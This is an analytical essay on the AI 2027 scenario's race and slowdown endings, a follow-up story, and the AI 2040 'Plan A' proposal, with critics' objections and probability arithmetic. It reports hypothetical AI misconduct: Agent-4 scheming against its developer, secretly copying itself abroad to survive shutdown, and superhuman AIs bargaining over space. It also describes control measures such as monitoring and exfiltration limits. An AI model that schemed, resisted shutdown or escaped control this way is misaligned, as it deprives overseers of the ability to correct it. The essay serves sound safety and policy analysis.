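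In the last part of the story, "So who rules the future?", the Oversight Committee controls the AIs but has mostly left democratic politics alone. According to AI 2027, this probably won't last, because voters will eventually realize where the power is and ask for it back. The committee might agree. Some members may want to share power, and if the members disagree, the AIs won't work for only one faction, which gives Congress a chance to step in. But some members are ambitious, and others have done things on their way up that they don't want a superintelligent investigator to find. The AI could also show them a way to keep power that looks safe, bloodless and even democratic. AI 2027 describes both outcomes, giving up power and keeping it, as plausible, and says the members most likely settled the matter privately in 2028.

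The short summary of *AI 2027* calls the last stage a "takeover" by the committee and says that the committee, thankfully, uses its power in a way that is largely good for the world. Someone who reads only the summary will think the story ends with decent but unelected rulers, while the full ending doesn't settle whether they are decent or whether they keep ruling.

Both endings have special economic zones full of robots, a basic income, a treaty that the AIs designed, and an AI called Consensus-1 that replaces the older ones. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, so the better outcome comes from about four extra months. An ordinary person in 2029 couldn't easily tell which ending they were living in. The endings differ in whether America's AI has the goals its makers intended, which only a few people at OpenBrain were ever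 in a position to check.

### What has to go right

The vote to slow down doesn't produce the good outcome by itself. These things also have to happen, roughly in this order:

1. OpenBrain has to find proof that Agent-4 is working against it, and Agent-4 has to let itself be shut down.
2. An AI that reasons in readable English has to be useful enough to keep OpenBrain competitive, and what it writes has to match what it is really thinking.
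3. The rival American companies have to give up their projects without a long fight. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in a footnote to the shared story that this would be a political and legal nightmare if the CEOs resisted.
4. Nobody can seize control of the AIs in the months when a few people have the chance.
5. China must not go to war, or pull decisively ahead, while OpenBrain is rebuilding its lead.
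6. The researchers have to find a training method that really gives an AI the intended goals, and they have to find it in about three months.
7. Alignment has to carry over from Safer-2 to Safer-3 and Safer-4, although by the end people can't check the work themselves.
8. China's AI has to be weaker than America's, and it has to prefer a bargain to a fight.
9. Both countries have to keep to the treaty through the months it takes to replace their chips.
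10. The committee has to allow a fair election in 2028.
11. Afterwards it has to give up its power or use it well.

Even if each item is fairly likely, it is much less likely that all eleven hold. Some items, such as a training method working, can't be secured by a decision the way a fair election can. If the sixth or seventh item fails, the slowdown ending probably turns into something like the race ending a few months late, with the same confident officials and the same smooth treaty. If the tenth or eleventh fails, people survive under a dictatorship.

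The second item might be easier than it looks. To its authors' knowledge, no leading company had put neuralese into its main models when AI 2027 was published in April 2025. AI 2027 also says that the first AIs to automate research may still think mostly in honest English. In that case the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic", because researchers would catch misalignment more easily. OpenBrain spends the first weeks of the slowdown restoring readable reasoning, which real companies might not have given up.

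### What the authors claim, and what Harms doubts

The authors didn't set out to write two endings. They wrote the story one period at a time until it ended, then threw it away and started again, without aiming for a particular result. This produced the race ending. They added the slowdown ending later, and it went through several versions. Kokotajlo and Lifland say it was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point.

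AI 2027 bases its race ending on what seemed most plausible at each step. It bases the slowdown ending on what seemed most likely to keep humans in control, starting from the same branch point. The slowdown can be the most likely way for humans to stay in control even if they are unlikely to do so. This difference is easy to miss on the page because the two endings have the same format and the same confident tone.

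AI 2027 favors the vote to slow down but doesn't recommend the ending that follows, which it says makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. It presents the slowdown ending as a best guess at how the world could "successfully muddle through", with luck, rude awakenings and virtuous people winning power struggles, and not as a plan to aim for. It adds that many people seem to be aiming for something like it, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, and asks the companies to write a scenario of their own, even if it is only ten pages long.

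Max Harms, commenting in a MIRI series whose contributors speak only for themselves, accepts most of the warning but rejects the hopeful part. He would put the loss of control mostly in 2028 rather than late 2027. He sees the slowdown as an exercise in hope. He doesn't mean that as an insult, since he has written such a story himself, but he wants authors to label these stories clearly. He acknowledges that the slowdown isn't meant to be realistic and guesses that he finds it even less realistic than its authors do.

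Put that way, Harms and AI 2027 disagree less than his phrase "wildly optimistic miracles" suggests. AI 2027 admits that it assumes good luck on alignment, and a skeptic would most expect to find the miracles in the sixth and seventh items on the list. The skeptic has to explain why hundreds of researchers, with AIs doing most of the work, would be unlikely to find a good method in a few months. The usual reason is that those AIs may be misaligned themselves. In the slowdown ending, the answer is that people can read Safer-1's reasoning. That is a decent answer while Safer-1 and Safer-2 are in charge, but it gets worse with every later model, and the researchers in the story know this.

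Harms also has doubts about the shared story, and these make a vote to slow down look less likely. He expects the world to be more chaotic and less concerned about safety than the story depicts. He points out that when 20% of Americans in the story name AI as the top problem, most people still aren't taking it seriously. He thinks many respectable people would dismiss the newspaper's report as hyperbole. He also expects no clear front-runner among the leading companies, and a company with rivals close behind would find a pause harder to justify.

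He still has some hope. He says everybody involved thinks it is plausible, if unlikely, that the world will reach 2050 without handing itself over to AI, and he expects people would then be fairly safe. He wants people to push hard for this outcome by slowing AI down early. His hopeful path splits from the dark one long before the vote on Agent-4.

### If Agent-4 fights back

Like Harms, Kokotajlo himself sees a flaw in the slowdown. He admits that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down, and he thinks a real system of that kind would probably find some way to resist.

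The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen then. A writer named Steven wrote it during MATS, an AI safety research training program, with help from Kokotajlo, Lifland and the rest of the group. It keeps the 2027 dates but makes two main changes. Agent-4 resists, and OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind, which is closer to the race Harms expects.

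In this version the public is angry before the leak, because a NeuroMorph system has caused the deaths of four hospital patients. Agent-4 expects a shutdown and secretly arranges for a copy of itself to reach China. The President shuts it down in late October, after tests that don't settle whether it is misaligned, but copies survive abroad. They offer their services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen accept. In December Iran attacks an American company's datacenter in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that they might respond with nuclear weapons if America doesn't stop.

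Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, so they negotiate with Elara-3, Elaris Labs' AI, which is on America's side. The Chinese AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining quarter for America and its allies. Governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first few months to enforce the treaty. People survive and settle the galaxies, but they lose three quarters of what they could have had.

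The first item on the list above fails in this story and humanity survives, which is some evidence that the list is too strict. But the story depends on different luck, since Elara-3 was already mostly aligned before the government took over its development. Steven says this is partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, and partly because having more companies at the frontier makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. He also made alignment slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo found the sudden upheaval and grand treaty a bit too fast and optimistic, but he takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

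This third ending also shows how much the hopeful branch depends on Agent-4's cooperation. In the original hopeful ending, America's deal gives it most of the resources in space and a dominant position on Earth. In the third ending, America also gets the world government, but only after a near-war, and it shares the universe with two AIs that care nothing about people.

### The dates and the odds

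October 2027 is now a year away, and the authors no longer treat 2027 as the likely date. Even at first, 2027 was only their mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their median, the date by which they thought there was an even chance, was somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding work was 2030, three years later than in the story.

MIRI's Harms explains the gap well. The authors built the scenario by repeatedly asking what was most plausible next, and people who plan this way usually finish late. Each step may be the most likely one, but a war, a financial crisis or a strict new law could interrupt any of them, and surprises can delay things much more than they can speed them up. The story leaves out such surprises because any particular one is unlikely. Harms predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and he wished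 the warning were more prominent.

In July 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* saying that changes to their forecast had made the median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, but that 2027 was still a serious possibility. In November they added another near the top, saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project still called 2027 a top possibility. It also argued that a similar story could take place in 2030 or 2035, because the plot depends more on how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research than on when it reaches that point.

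The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, described the scenario as fiction that people had wrongly taken for science, and reported that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan felt misled. Marcus is right that the dates have slipped. "Postponed" is a little unfair, since *AI 2027* never said that AGI was expected in 2027 on balance. But it did put the year in its title and explain it in a footnote, so a policymaker who remembers only the title can reasonably complain.

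*AI 2027* gives no percentage for either ending, so their odds are harder to judge. The best clue is that the authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown afterwards. Harms took them to be predicting a strong chance that everyone would be effectively dead within six years. According to Axios, the group's position by July 2026, when it published *AI 2040*, was that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

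## The hopeful path written at length: AI 2040

Critics of *AI 2027* mostly disputed its dates and odds. Those objections don't work well against *AI 2040*, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote it as advice. Its critics mostly attack the plan itself or doubt that any government would try it.

The opening years of AI 2040 are close to a forecast. In 2027 and 2028 the AI companies get richer and their AIs get better, but people still have to manage the AIs, even in programming. By the 2028 election, AI is the subject Americans talk about most. Kokotajlo said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that events could go this way, although he expects them to move a bit faster. Once the new president has to choose a policy, AI 2040 stipulates that America makes only good decisions, while other countries do what it predicts they really would.

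### Five plans

The authors give the president five options and recommend the last:

- Plan D stands for "default" or "do nothing". The companies race through an intelligence explosion, in which AIs take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster. The government puts AIs to work on weapons and robot factories to beat China.
- Plan C is to "burn the lead". The government adds safety rules but insists on staying ahead of China, so the rules can cost a few months at most.
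- Plan B is Plan C plus a campaign, possibly including sabotage, to hold back China's AI projects.
- Plan S is to "shut it all down", by agreement with China.
- Plan A is an agreement with China to keep going, slowly and in the open.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is roughly Plan C, so the group now advises against its own earlier hopeful ending. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, America tries to negotiate, but the talks fail because it won't let China verify American compliance.

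AI 2040 tells Plan A at length, year by year, and only sketches the other plans. One author explained in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that the short scenarios "trailed off, ending ambiguously". A reader had asked why Plan S leaves out human intelligence enhancement, which means using genetics or brain implants to make people smarter. The author thought enhancement mattered less than its supporters believe, and noted that smarter people might race to superintelligence faster. Because the subject also annoys people, the author wanted to raise it only if it was important.

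The reader had good reason to press the point, because supporters of a shutdown need to say what the world would do with the extra decades, and making people wiser and smarter is one of their main answers. The author replied that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence would take at least forty years. That may be right, but anyone comparing the two plans is still comparing a finished story with one that stops early. The authors do say that Plan S is a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A.

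### Finding the chips

According to *Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, Plan A begins with both countries declaring their compute, meaning the computing power in their AI chips. The whole world then pauses the training of new models and resumes it under joint rules after a long negotiation. Both governments have the necessary infrastructure by 2030.

Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that China agrees to the deal partly because its leaders share some of America's fears about losing control of AI. They are also losing the race, so a tie that both sides enforce would suit them. Because neither country trusts the other, AI 2040 proposes terms meant to work even if each side cheats as much as it can.

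New chips are easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. The two governments tell those factories to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. AI 2040 estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most sit in data centers that use as much electricity as a small city and sales records lead to most of the rest. Both countries then move their chips into licensed data centers, where the other side's inspectors can install monitoring devices. Engineers would need a year or two to get the devices ready. According to 80,000 Hours, the first ones would cost less than $10 billion in total, and they would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center.

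AI 2040 assumes the worst about the missing 1.5%, that China hides those chips and secretly trains the most dangerous AI it can. Part of the scenario follows such a project, which has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million by the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research. AI 2040 calculates that with so little compute, the project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, and puts its chance of succeeding below 10%. A reader commenting on another post by the AI Futures Project objected that China would gain even if the project failed, because the deal slows America down. But that gives China a reason to sign whether or not it cheats, and AI 2040 already counts on it.

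The deal also requires what *AI 2040* calls total research transparency. Companies have to publish how they train their models, including their alignment methods, though customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous practices or hidden biases, and rival companies and countries can catch up, which makes it harder for a few executives to control the only powerful AIs. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a sympathetic reader describes this openness as the main way regulators would decide what to allow.

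The most unusual part of the plan is that the two countries agree in advance on how to destroy each other's new data centers. Compute keeps growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with ten or a hundred times as many chips. To prevent this, each country holds kill switches for the other's new chips, or builds its new data centers in a third country where the other could destroy them without killing anyone. America builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada. AI 2040 calls this mutually assured compute destruction. One reader, relying on a chatbot's figures, objected that Mongolia's whole power grid could supply only about two very large training runs. Kokotajlo's group answered that the countries would build new power plants there along with the data centers.

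### The 2030s

In the early 2030s the two countries let AI progress speed up again. The existing companies still train the AIs and sell access to them, but under a shared limit on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same time. Anyone in the world can use the AIs. Other countries follow the rules in return for data centers and a share of the new wealth.

Around 2035 the governments stop raising the ceiling, because the AIs have reached the level of the best human experts. Alexander says the plan is to keep them at that level for about ten years, but in the scenario superintelligence arrives in 2040, which leaves only about five. The ten years make more sense if counted from the start of the deal.

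Alexander gives three main reasons for not waiting fifty years instead. Arms treaties tend to break down, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The hidden chips could start to benefit whoever hid them after a decade or so. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so one day a university laboratory could train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't find every machine. He adds a reason that the main text leaves out: the risks of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters continue while the world waits, and at some point they exceed the remaining risk from AI.

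People in the scenario don't experience any of this as a slowdown. Economic growth reaches about 85% in 2032–33, and the governments cap it at one doubling a year by selling a limited number of compute permits. The sales pay for a citizen's dividend, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and rises to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the collapse in prices. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs. According to a footnote, the world economy grows about 200-fold over the decade, or between seven and eight doublings.

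Growth that fast could itself start an arms race. If America's economy grew 150% a year and China's 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. So the countries confine the fastest growth to special economic zones, where they can all monitor it. Both endings of *AI 2027* have similar zones, but AIs run them and nobody can really check what happens there.

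Safety in the mid-2030s depends on control, which means keeping an AI from doing harm even if it wants to. Guards look for storage drives on people leaving the data centers, and the internet connections are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behavior. The AIs still reason in readable English because nobody needs the speed of neuralese. Researchers build misaligned AIs to study how they behave, and they prepare to bargain with any AI that escapes. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a superintelligence.

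Once researchers trust the AIs enough, they put billions of them to work on alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that human researchers alone probably couldn't solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion honest AIs thinking a hundred times faster might do it in a few years. If they fail, the pause continues.

In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi's collection of responses, one commenter finds this period impossible to believe. With millions of AIs as good as the best human experts, he would expect superintelligence within a few years, whatever the treaty says. *AI 2040* argues that a strict ceiling and good control can hold that long, and that if control stops working at a lower level of ability, the world should pause there. The plan would survive that change, although the dividend and the rapid cures for disease might not.

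### The handover, and what went into the epilogue

Around 2040, when people are very sure that their AIs are aligned, governments hand an AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". Presidents and party leaders keep making everyday policy, but the AI controls things like nuclear missiles, and it refuses if somebody tries to launch them for no reason or stage a coup. AI 2040 argues that by then the biggest remaining dangers come from people.

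Superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Alexander says it comes so soon only "for narrative flow". If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be certain it was safe, he thinks people should give them that long. The date in the title is therefore one of the work's less important claims.

The main text doesn't describe what happens next. According to Alexander, the superintelligences solve whatever philosophical problems have solutions and help governments plan humanity's future in space. The group moved this to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they worried that details such as what kind of auction should allocate galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that politicians would know or care about some of the concepts even in the main text.

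AI 2040's epilogue gives everyone a claim on a share of the universe, which they can sell, under rules against slavery and torture. One reader doubted that people who don't care about space would sell their shares, since nobody on Earth would have enough money to buy them, and also worried about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another asked why AIs clever enough to define torture wouldn't settle the rest of moral philosophy first. An author replied that leaving most of these questions to the AIs is probably right, and that the group had described possible answers to make the ending more concrete. The author also admitted that getting AIs to be good at philosophy may be very hard, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

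### Better algorithms, and dry tinder

Zvi listed the ten most common objections to the plan, but many of the replies he collected fit none of them. The objections below have drawn the most substantial answers.

Counting chips helps only if dangerous AI needs a lot of them. A reader of the announcement argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that total research transparency would spread the algorithm everywhere. He wanted secrecy laws like those America has used for radar, with the United States and China each placing officials in the other's laboratories.

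Kokotajlo's group replied that publishing algorithms makes companies less willing to spend on new ones, because rivals can copy them at once. They want progress to come mostly from adding chips, which inspectors can count and governments can destroy. Another participant pointed out that if only Washington and Beijing had the efficient algorithm, both could run it secretly, so the secrecy laws wouldn't save the deal either. The critic accepted that this would still probably end in extinction, but thought any delay was worth having.

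The group's claim about incentives is the weak point in its reply. Researchers like to publish, and companies have attracted them by letting them do so. Romeo Dean, a co-author, conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. One reader, who had doubted the regulators from the start, wrote a short scenario in which an Indian company publishes a way of making its AI more pleasant to use that also makes it smarter. The American regulator has 200 employees, 50 of whom joined because a floating data center was harming fish. By the time anyone raises the matter with the President, everyone has copied the method. The reader thinks rules like these could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most.

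Tom Davidson's objection is about what happens if the deal fails. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he imagines a city that stops a fire at its gates and then builds enormous structures out of tinder to study the fire, though he admits the analogy is flawed. Chips pile up during the deal, and so do banned techniques, because companies publish their ideas even when regulators forbid anyone to use them. A country that broke the agreement could use all of them at once, and by then many more companies and countries would have enough compute to try.

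*AI 2040* accounts for this, which is why mutually assured compute destruction is so important to the plan. But destroying compute addresses only half of Davidson's worry. A government can blow up a data center, but it can't erase knowledge of a published algorithm, so a collapse wouldn't quite return everyone to where they started. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), a review that places the work "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty", also discusses the possibility that a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion even without the plan. In that case, Plan A could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent.

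*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out another gap. The scenario explains in detail how regulators supervise companies, but gives no procedure for America and China to settle a dispute over what those regulators should ban. Two countries that can cripple each other's economies would surely want one before signing. Kokotajlo's model for settling such disputes is the cooperation between America and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when hundreds of officials were constantly in touch. That worked while they had a common enemy, and the plan assumes that both governments will come to see runaway AI as one.

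### Cutting the chips instead

Some readers who accept the danger think the plan builds far too many chips. A staff member at Lightcone, the organization that helped produce *AI 2040*, has proposed Plan A*, which heavily restricts compute and puts less emphasis on algorithms. He thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

The reader with the fish scenario would go further and destroy many existing chips, the factories, and the machines that print the finest circuits. He would also disperse the people who know how to build them. He estimates that if the deal then broke down, countries would need 10 to 20 years to get back to training advanced AI, and could use that time to make a new deal. He also trusts governments more to control large physical objects than to judge research papers.

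One of the authors conceded that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but still worried about cheating. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little if chips were plentiful, but it might be ahead of everyone if no one else had any. The critic replied that chips wear out after about five years, that spies would probably find the project, and that a country willing to blow up its own chip factories would readily bomb someone else's. Neither side has much evidence on how well a secret project could hide for decades, and the authors say their model doesn't settle the question.

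### Whether any government would do this

The stipulation about America is the easiest part to attack. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who admired the work, objected that American politicians would have to adopt the AI safety community's whole worldview by 2028, including the link between AI and China. He also noted that the government never takes over the AI companies, although the law might allow it and voters might love it. Nationalization would be easier to explain to voters than transparent data centers in Mongolia.

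Alexander admits that readers may be skeptical about the political will. AI 2040 explains it by having AI forecasting tools become so good that voters and politicians rely on them and can see which policies would end badly. That might explain good decisions in the mid-2030s, but it does little to explain the president's decision to make the deal, which has to come years earlier, with tools not much better than today's.

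One reader complained that the scenario treats "China" as a single actor. The deal would make ordinary Chinese people richer, but Xi Jinping and the people around him, who would have to sign it, might lose power. Another reader answered that these leaders would lose more if America won the race. That is probably true if they expect superintelligence soon, but the same reader thinks they currently see AI as an ordinary economic and military technology.

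The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at between 5% and 20%. Kokotajlo cites about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures imply a chance of between 4% and 17% that the world takes this path and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't expect people to solve the problems in time.

### The price of waiting

The usual objection to slowing a technology down is that people lose its benefits. Alexander writes that stopping technological progress is historically one of the worst bets a society can make, but he argues that Plan A isn't slow by ordinary standards. It promises a cure for cancer by 2035, whereas an optimistic investor might hope for one by 2050.

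Alexander wrote that if AI was only going to bring a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and none of it really matters. A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that it would matter, because the plan would delay those inventions for nothing. Alexander's comparison with the optimistic investor works only if AI can do what he expects, because otherwise the world gets the inspectors and the ceiling without the boom.

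Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, doubts the boom even granting the technology. He thinks the economic argument "isn't great" and wonders what that does to the policies built on it. A reader of the announcement asked whether the growth depended on too many things going right, including robots that can build power plants and factories. Kokotajlo's group replied that bottlenecks exist but aren't severe enough to prevent this growth, and that a company close to automating AI research is probably close to capable robots too. Another reader, with factory experience, disagreed about the robots, saying that folding sheet metal looks simple but is extremely hard to teach a machine, and that many basic factory tasks need an expert. The doubters may well be right about the speed. A slower boom would shrink the dividend and make it harder to win support for the plan, but it wouldn't damage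 the safety argument, which depends only on the inspections and the ceiling working.

Slowing down also has immediate drawbacks. The critic who wants to dismantle the chip industry guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as bad as the one his own proposal would cause. Another reader was as afraid of American and Chinese officials monitoring the world's computers as of superintelligence. The privacy rules for customers partly address this fear, but people would have to trust both governments to follow them.

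### What the detail bought

Lawfare describes the group's method as "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by writing out how it would work in practice. Most of the arguments above were possible only because AI 2040 did this. Critics could not have checked the power supply of a plan that went no further than "cooperate with China". Some AI 2040 authors have also changed their minds since publication. Dean gave up part of the argument about transparency, and Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that slowing America would also slow Chinese companies, because they rely heavily on American progress.

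Detail can also make a plan look more rigid than its authors intend. Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, objected that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for trial and error. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group said the exact opposite was true. Alexander reports that they consider the timetable provisional and would recommend going slower or faster if that turned out to be wiser. But a reader who has followed fifteen years of dated events could reasonably think the dates are part of the proposal.

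Less obviously, the stipulation that makes Plan A possible would make several rival plans possible too. AI 2040's main argument against a shutdown is that the agreement would eventually fall apart. The critic who wants to dismantle the chip industry thinks that doing so would make a collapse much less dangerous, and he asked why governments with enough political will for Plan A couldn't do it. One of AI 2040's authors agreed that they very well might have the will for that too. The detail has shown fairly well whether Plan A is coherent, but showing that it is better than Plan S would require writing Plan S with equal care, giving it an equally wise America, and following it to the end.

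## What a branching story claims

Comparing Plan A with a shutdown, or the race ending with the slowdown ending, means comparing what follows from different decisions. A reader can take four claims from a comparison like that, and they are easy to mix up:

1. Each choice has a certain chance of happening.
2. A good outcome has a certain chance after each choice.
3. A good outcome has a certain chance overall, before anybody has chosen.
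4. The choice caused the difference, so the same world would have turned out differently if people had chosen otherwise.

The notation of conditional probability keeps them apart. For *AI 2027*, P(slow) is the probability that the Oversight Committee votes to slow down. P(good | slow) is the probability of a good outcome given that it does, with the upright bar standing for "given". P(race) and P(good | race) work the same way for the other vote. Since the committee has to vote one way or the other, the overall chance of a good outcome is

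P(good) = P(slow) × P(good | slow) + P(race) × P(good | race).

These numbers don't show whether the vote affected the outcome. A committee is more likely to slow down if the evidence is clear, its members are careful and China is far behind, and those conditions would probably lead to a better outcome whichever way the vote went. Similarly, people who take vitamins may be healthier mostly because health-conscious people buy vitamins. To measure the vote's effect, someone would have to change the vote and leave everything else alone. Statisticians write P(good | do(slow)) for the chance of a good outcome if the vote were set to "slow" in this way.

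The notation also helps sort out what critics disagree with. One of the main criticisms of *AI 2040* that Zvi collected is that America would never adopt Plan A. That objection concerns the chance that a president picks the plan, and it can be true even if the plan would work very well. In the MIRI post, Harms's complaint about miracles in the slowdown ending is mostly a doubt about P(good | slow). Zvi also thinks that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A and say so plainly, and that they can respectably decline to discuss the hypothetical. Those people reject the story before the choice, so the odds after it don't matter to them.

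### An example with invented numbers

*AI 2027* gives no odds for either ending, so the numbers in this example are invented and show only how the arithmetic works.

The slowdown ending needs about eleven things to go right after the vote, which fit into six broader conditions. OpenBrain has to expose Agent-4 and shut it down, stay competitive with an AI that reasons in English, and find a training method that aligns this AI and its successors. China must neither attack nor pull ahead, both countries have to keep to their treaty, and the committee has to give up its power or use it well. Suppose each condition has a probability of 0.8, which sounds comfortable. Suppose also that they are independent, so that success in one says nothing about the others. Then

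P(good | slow) = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Now let P(slow) be 0.3 and P(good | race) be 0.05. Then

P(good) = 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.7 × 0.05 ≈ 0.11.

A good outcome has about an 11% chance, but giving one good ending and one bad ending equal standing suggests 50%. For the odds to match that layout, the committee would have to be equally likely to vote either way, a slowdown would always have to end well, and a race would always have to end badly.

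The result depends heavily on the figure for each condition:

| Chance of each condition | P(good \| slow) | P(good) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 7% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 19% |

Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of a treaty holding is 0.7 or 0.9, yet P(good | slow) is more than four times higher in the bottom row than in the top one. The number of conditions is also partly arbitrary. With all eleven at 0.8, P(good | slow) drops to 0.09. Someone who splits the story into smaller steps should give each step a higher probability, and with eleven steps each would need about 0.885 to give 0.26 again. A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by splitting it into enough steps without raising the probability of each.

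The conditions probably aren't independent, either. If they all succeeded or failed together, P(good | slow) would be 0.8. It could also be zero, because six conditions that each fail a fifth of the time could be arranged so that at least one always fails. A more realistic case has a common cause, such as government competence. If half of all possible governments gave each condition a chance of 0.95 and the other half only 0.65, the average would still be 0.8, but P(good | slow) would rise to 0.41 and P(good) to about 16%.

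Both kinds of dependence appear in *AI 2027*. Once OpenBrain's AI has to reason in English, it is harder for the AI to hide bad goals and for an insider to plant secret loyalties in it, so one success helps with two conditions. When the President hands OpenBrain most of its rivals' computing power, he protects its lead over China but also frightens China into considering war. The positive links seem more common, since careful people tend to be careful about several things, so 0.26 is probably a little low for conditions that average 0.8.

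The conditions may not average 0.8, though. In the story, researchers find a working alignment method in about three months. Kokotajlo said on Rodriguez and Cox's podcast that a few months are probably not enough and that this kind of work very obviously takes longer. If that condition alone falls to 0.3 and the others stay at 0.8, P(good | slow) drops to 0.10.

The example also starts at the vote, which might never happen. The committee meets only because OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 and someone leaks their memo. In a footnote, *AI 2027* calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. If the chance of catching it were one half, and failing to catch it were as dangerous as racing, the 11% would become 8%.

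### Which number matters to whom

A member of the Oversight Committee who is deciding how to vote needs to compare the 26% chance of a good outcome with a slowdown to the 5% chance without one. On these numbers, slowing down makes a good outcome about five times as likely, which is a strong reason to vote for it. The 11% figure doesn't help her, because it depends on how likely the committee is to vote for a slowdown, and her own vote is part of that. It is more useful to a citizen who can't affect the vote.

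People who want to improve the odds need all of the numbers. If they made it certain that the committee would vote to slow down, the chance of a good outcome would rise from 11% to 26%. Raising the probability of each later condition from 0.8 to 0.9 would bring it only to 19%. Doing both would bring it to 53%, because a vote to slow down is worth more when the later steps are likely to work. Winning the vote alone would give less than half of that increase.

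The biggest disagreement is probably about P(good | race). Kokotajlo and his co-authors write in *AI 2027* that most people they have talked to at the leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown, because they think their AIs won't be misaligned. Raising P(good | race) from 0.05 to 0.2 doubles the overall chance of a good outcome to 22%. Someone who put it at 0.9 would see the vote as nearly irrelevant, or would vote to race to stay ahead of China. That person should also assign higher probabilities to several of the conditions in the slowdown ending, since an AI that is easy to align would also be easy to align after a slowdown.

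The answer also depends on what counts as good. Rodriguez and Cox write that *AI 2027* ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so by their description neither ending is good. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that most people in the slowdown ending do very well compared with what they expected in 2025. If survival alone counts as good, the condition about the committee no longer applies and P(good) rises to about 13%. The increase is small here, but it would be large for anyone who thinks the committee would probably keep its power.

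### The case for branching

Someone who defends the fork in *AI 2027* could argue like this:

1. The world is the same in both endings up to the vote, including the evidence, the company's lead and the people on the committee.
2. At the branch point, only the vote differs.
3. In each ending, later events follow plausibly from earlier ones.
4. One ending is far better than the other.
5. Therefore the vote can decide which kind of future people get.

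This is a decent argument because its opening premises rule out the possibility that the good ending began in a luckier world, which an ordinary forecast can't do. They come close to the "do" version of the question, in which somebody changes the vote and nothing else. The argument also doesn't require the endings to be equally likely. A doctor can honestly tell a patient that an operation might save him, and describe what recovery would look like, even if most such operations fail.

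The conclusion is only that the vote *can* decide the outcome. To show that slowing down improves the odds, the writer would have to compare everything that might follow each vote, but a story follows only one path from each. Comparing the two paths is still informative if both are typical of what would follow. So the argument depends mostly on its third premise, and on what "plausibly" means there.

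### Three problems with the fork

#### The two branches get different amounts of luck

Kokotajlo's group steered only the slowdown ending toward a particular result, which means it picked that path partly for where it ends.

A reader who compares only the endings of *AI 2027* will credit the vote to slow down with events it didn't guarantee. One is the success of the lie detector that helps to convict Agent-4. According to a footnote, the AI companies already had lie detectors but ignored them because they raised so many false alarms. After the vote, the alignment team trains a better one on lies it finds in Agent-4's messages, and it works. The vote gives the team time to try, but doesn't ensure that they will succeed. Another is that the rival companies' leaders accept token payments for their computing power and file no lawsuits.

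The race ending could have had some luck too. *AI 2027* says in another footnote that it's quite plausible Agent-4 would care about human well-being, rights and preferences at least to some extent. A race ending based on that possibility could have let people survive in reasonable comfort. That makes four possible stories, because people can race or slow down with either ordinary or good luck. *AI 2027* covers racing with ordinary luck and slowing down with good luck. Readers would learn the most about the vote from the missing story about slowing down with ordinary luck, which might well end in an AI takeover in the middle of 2028.

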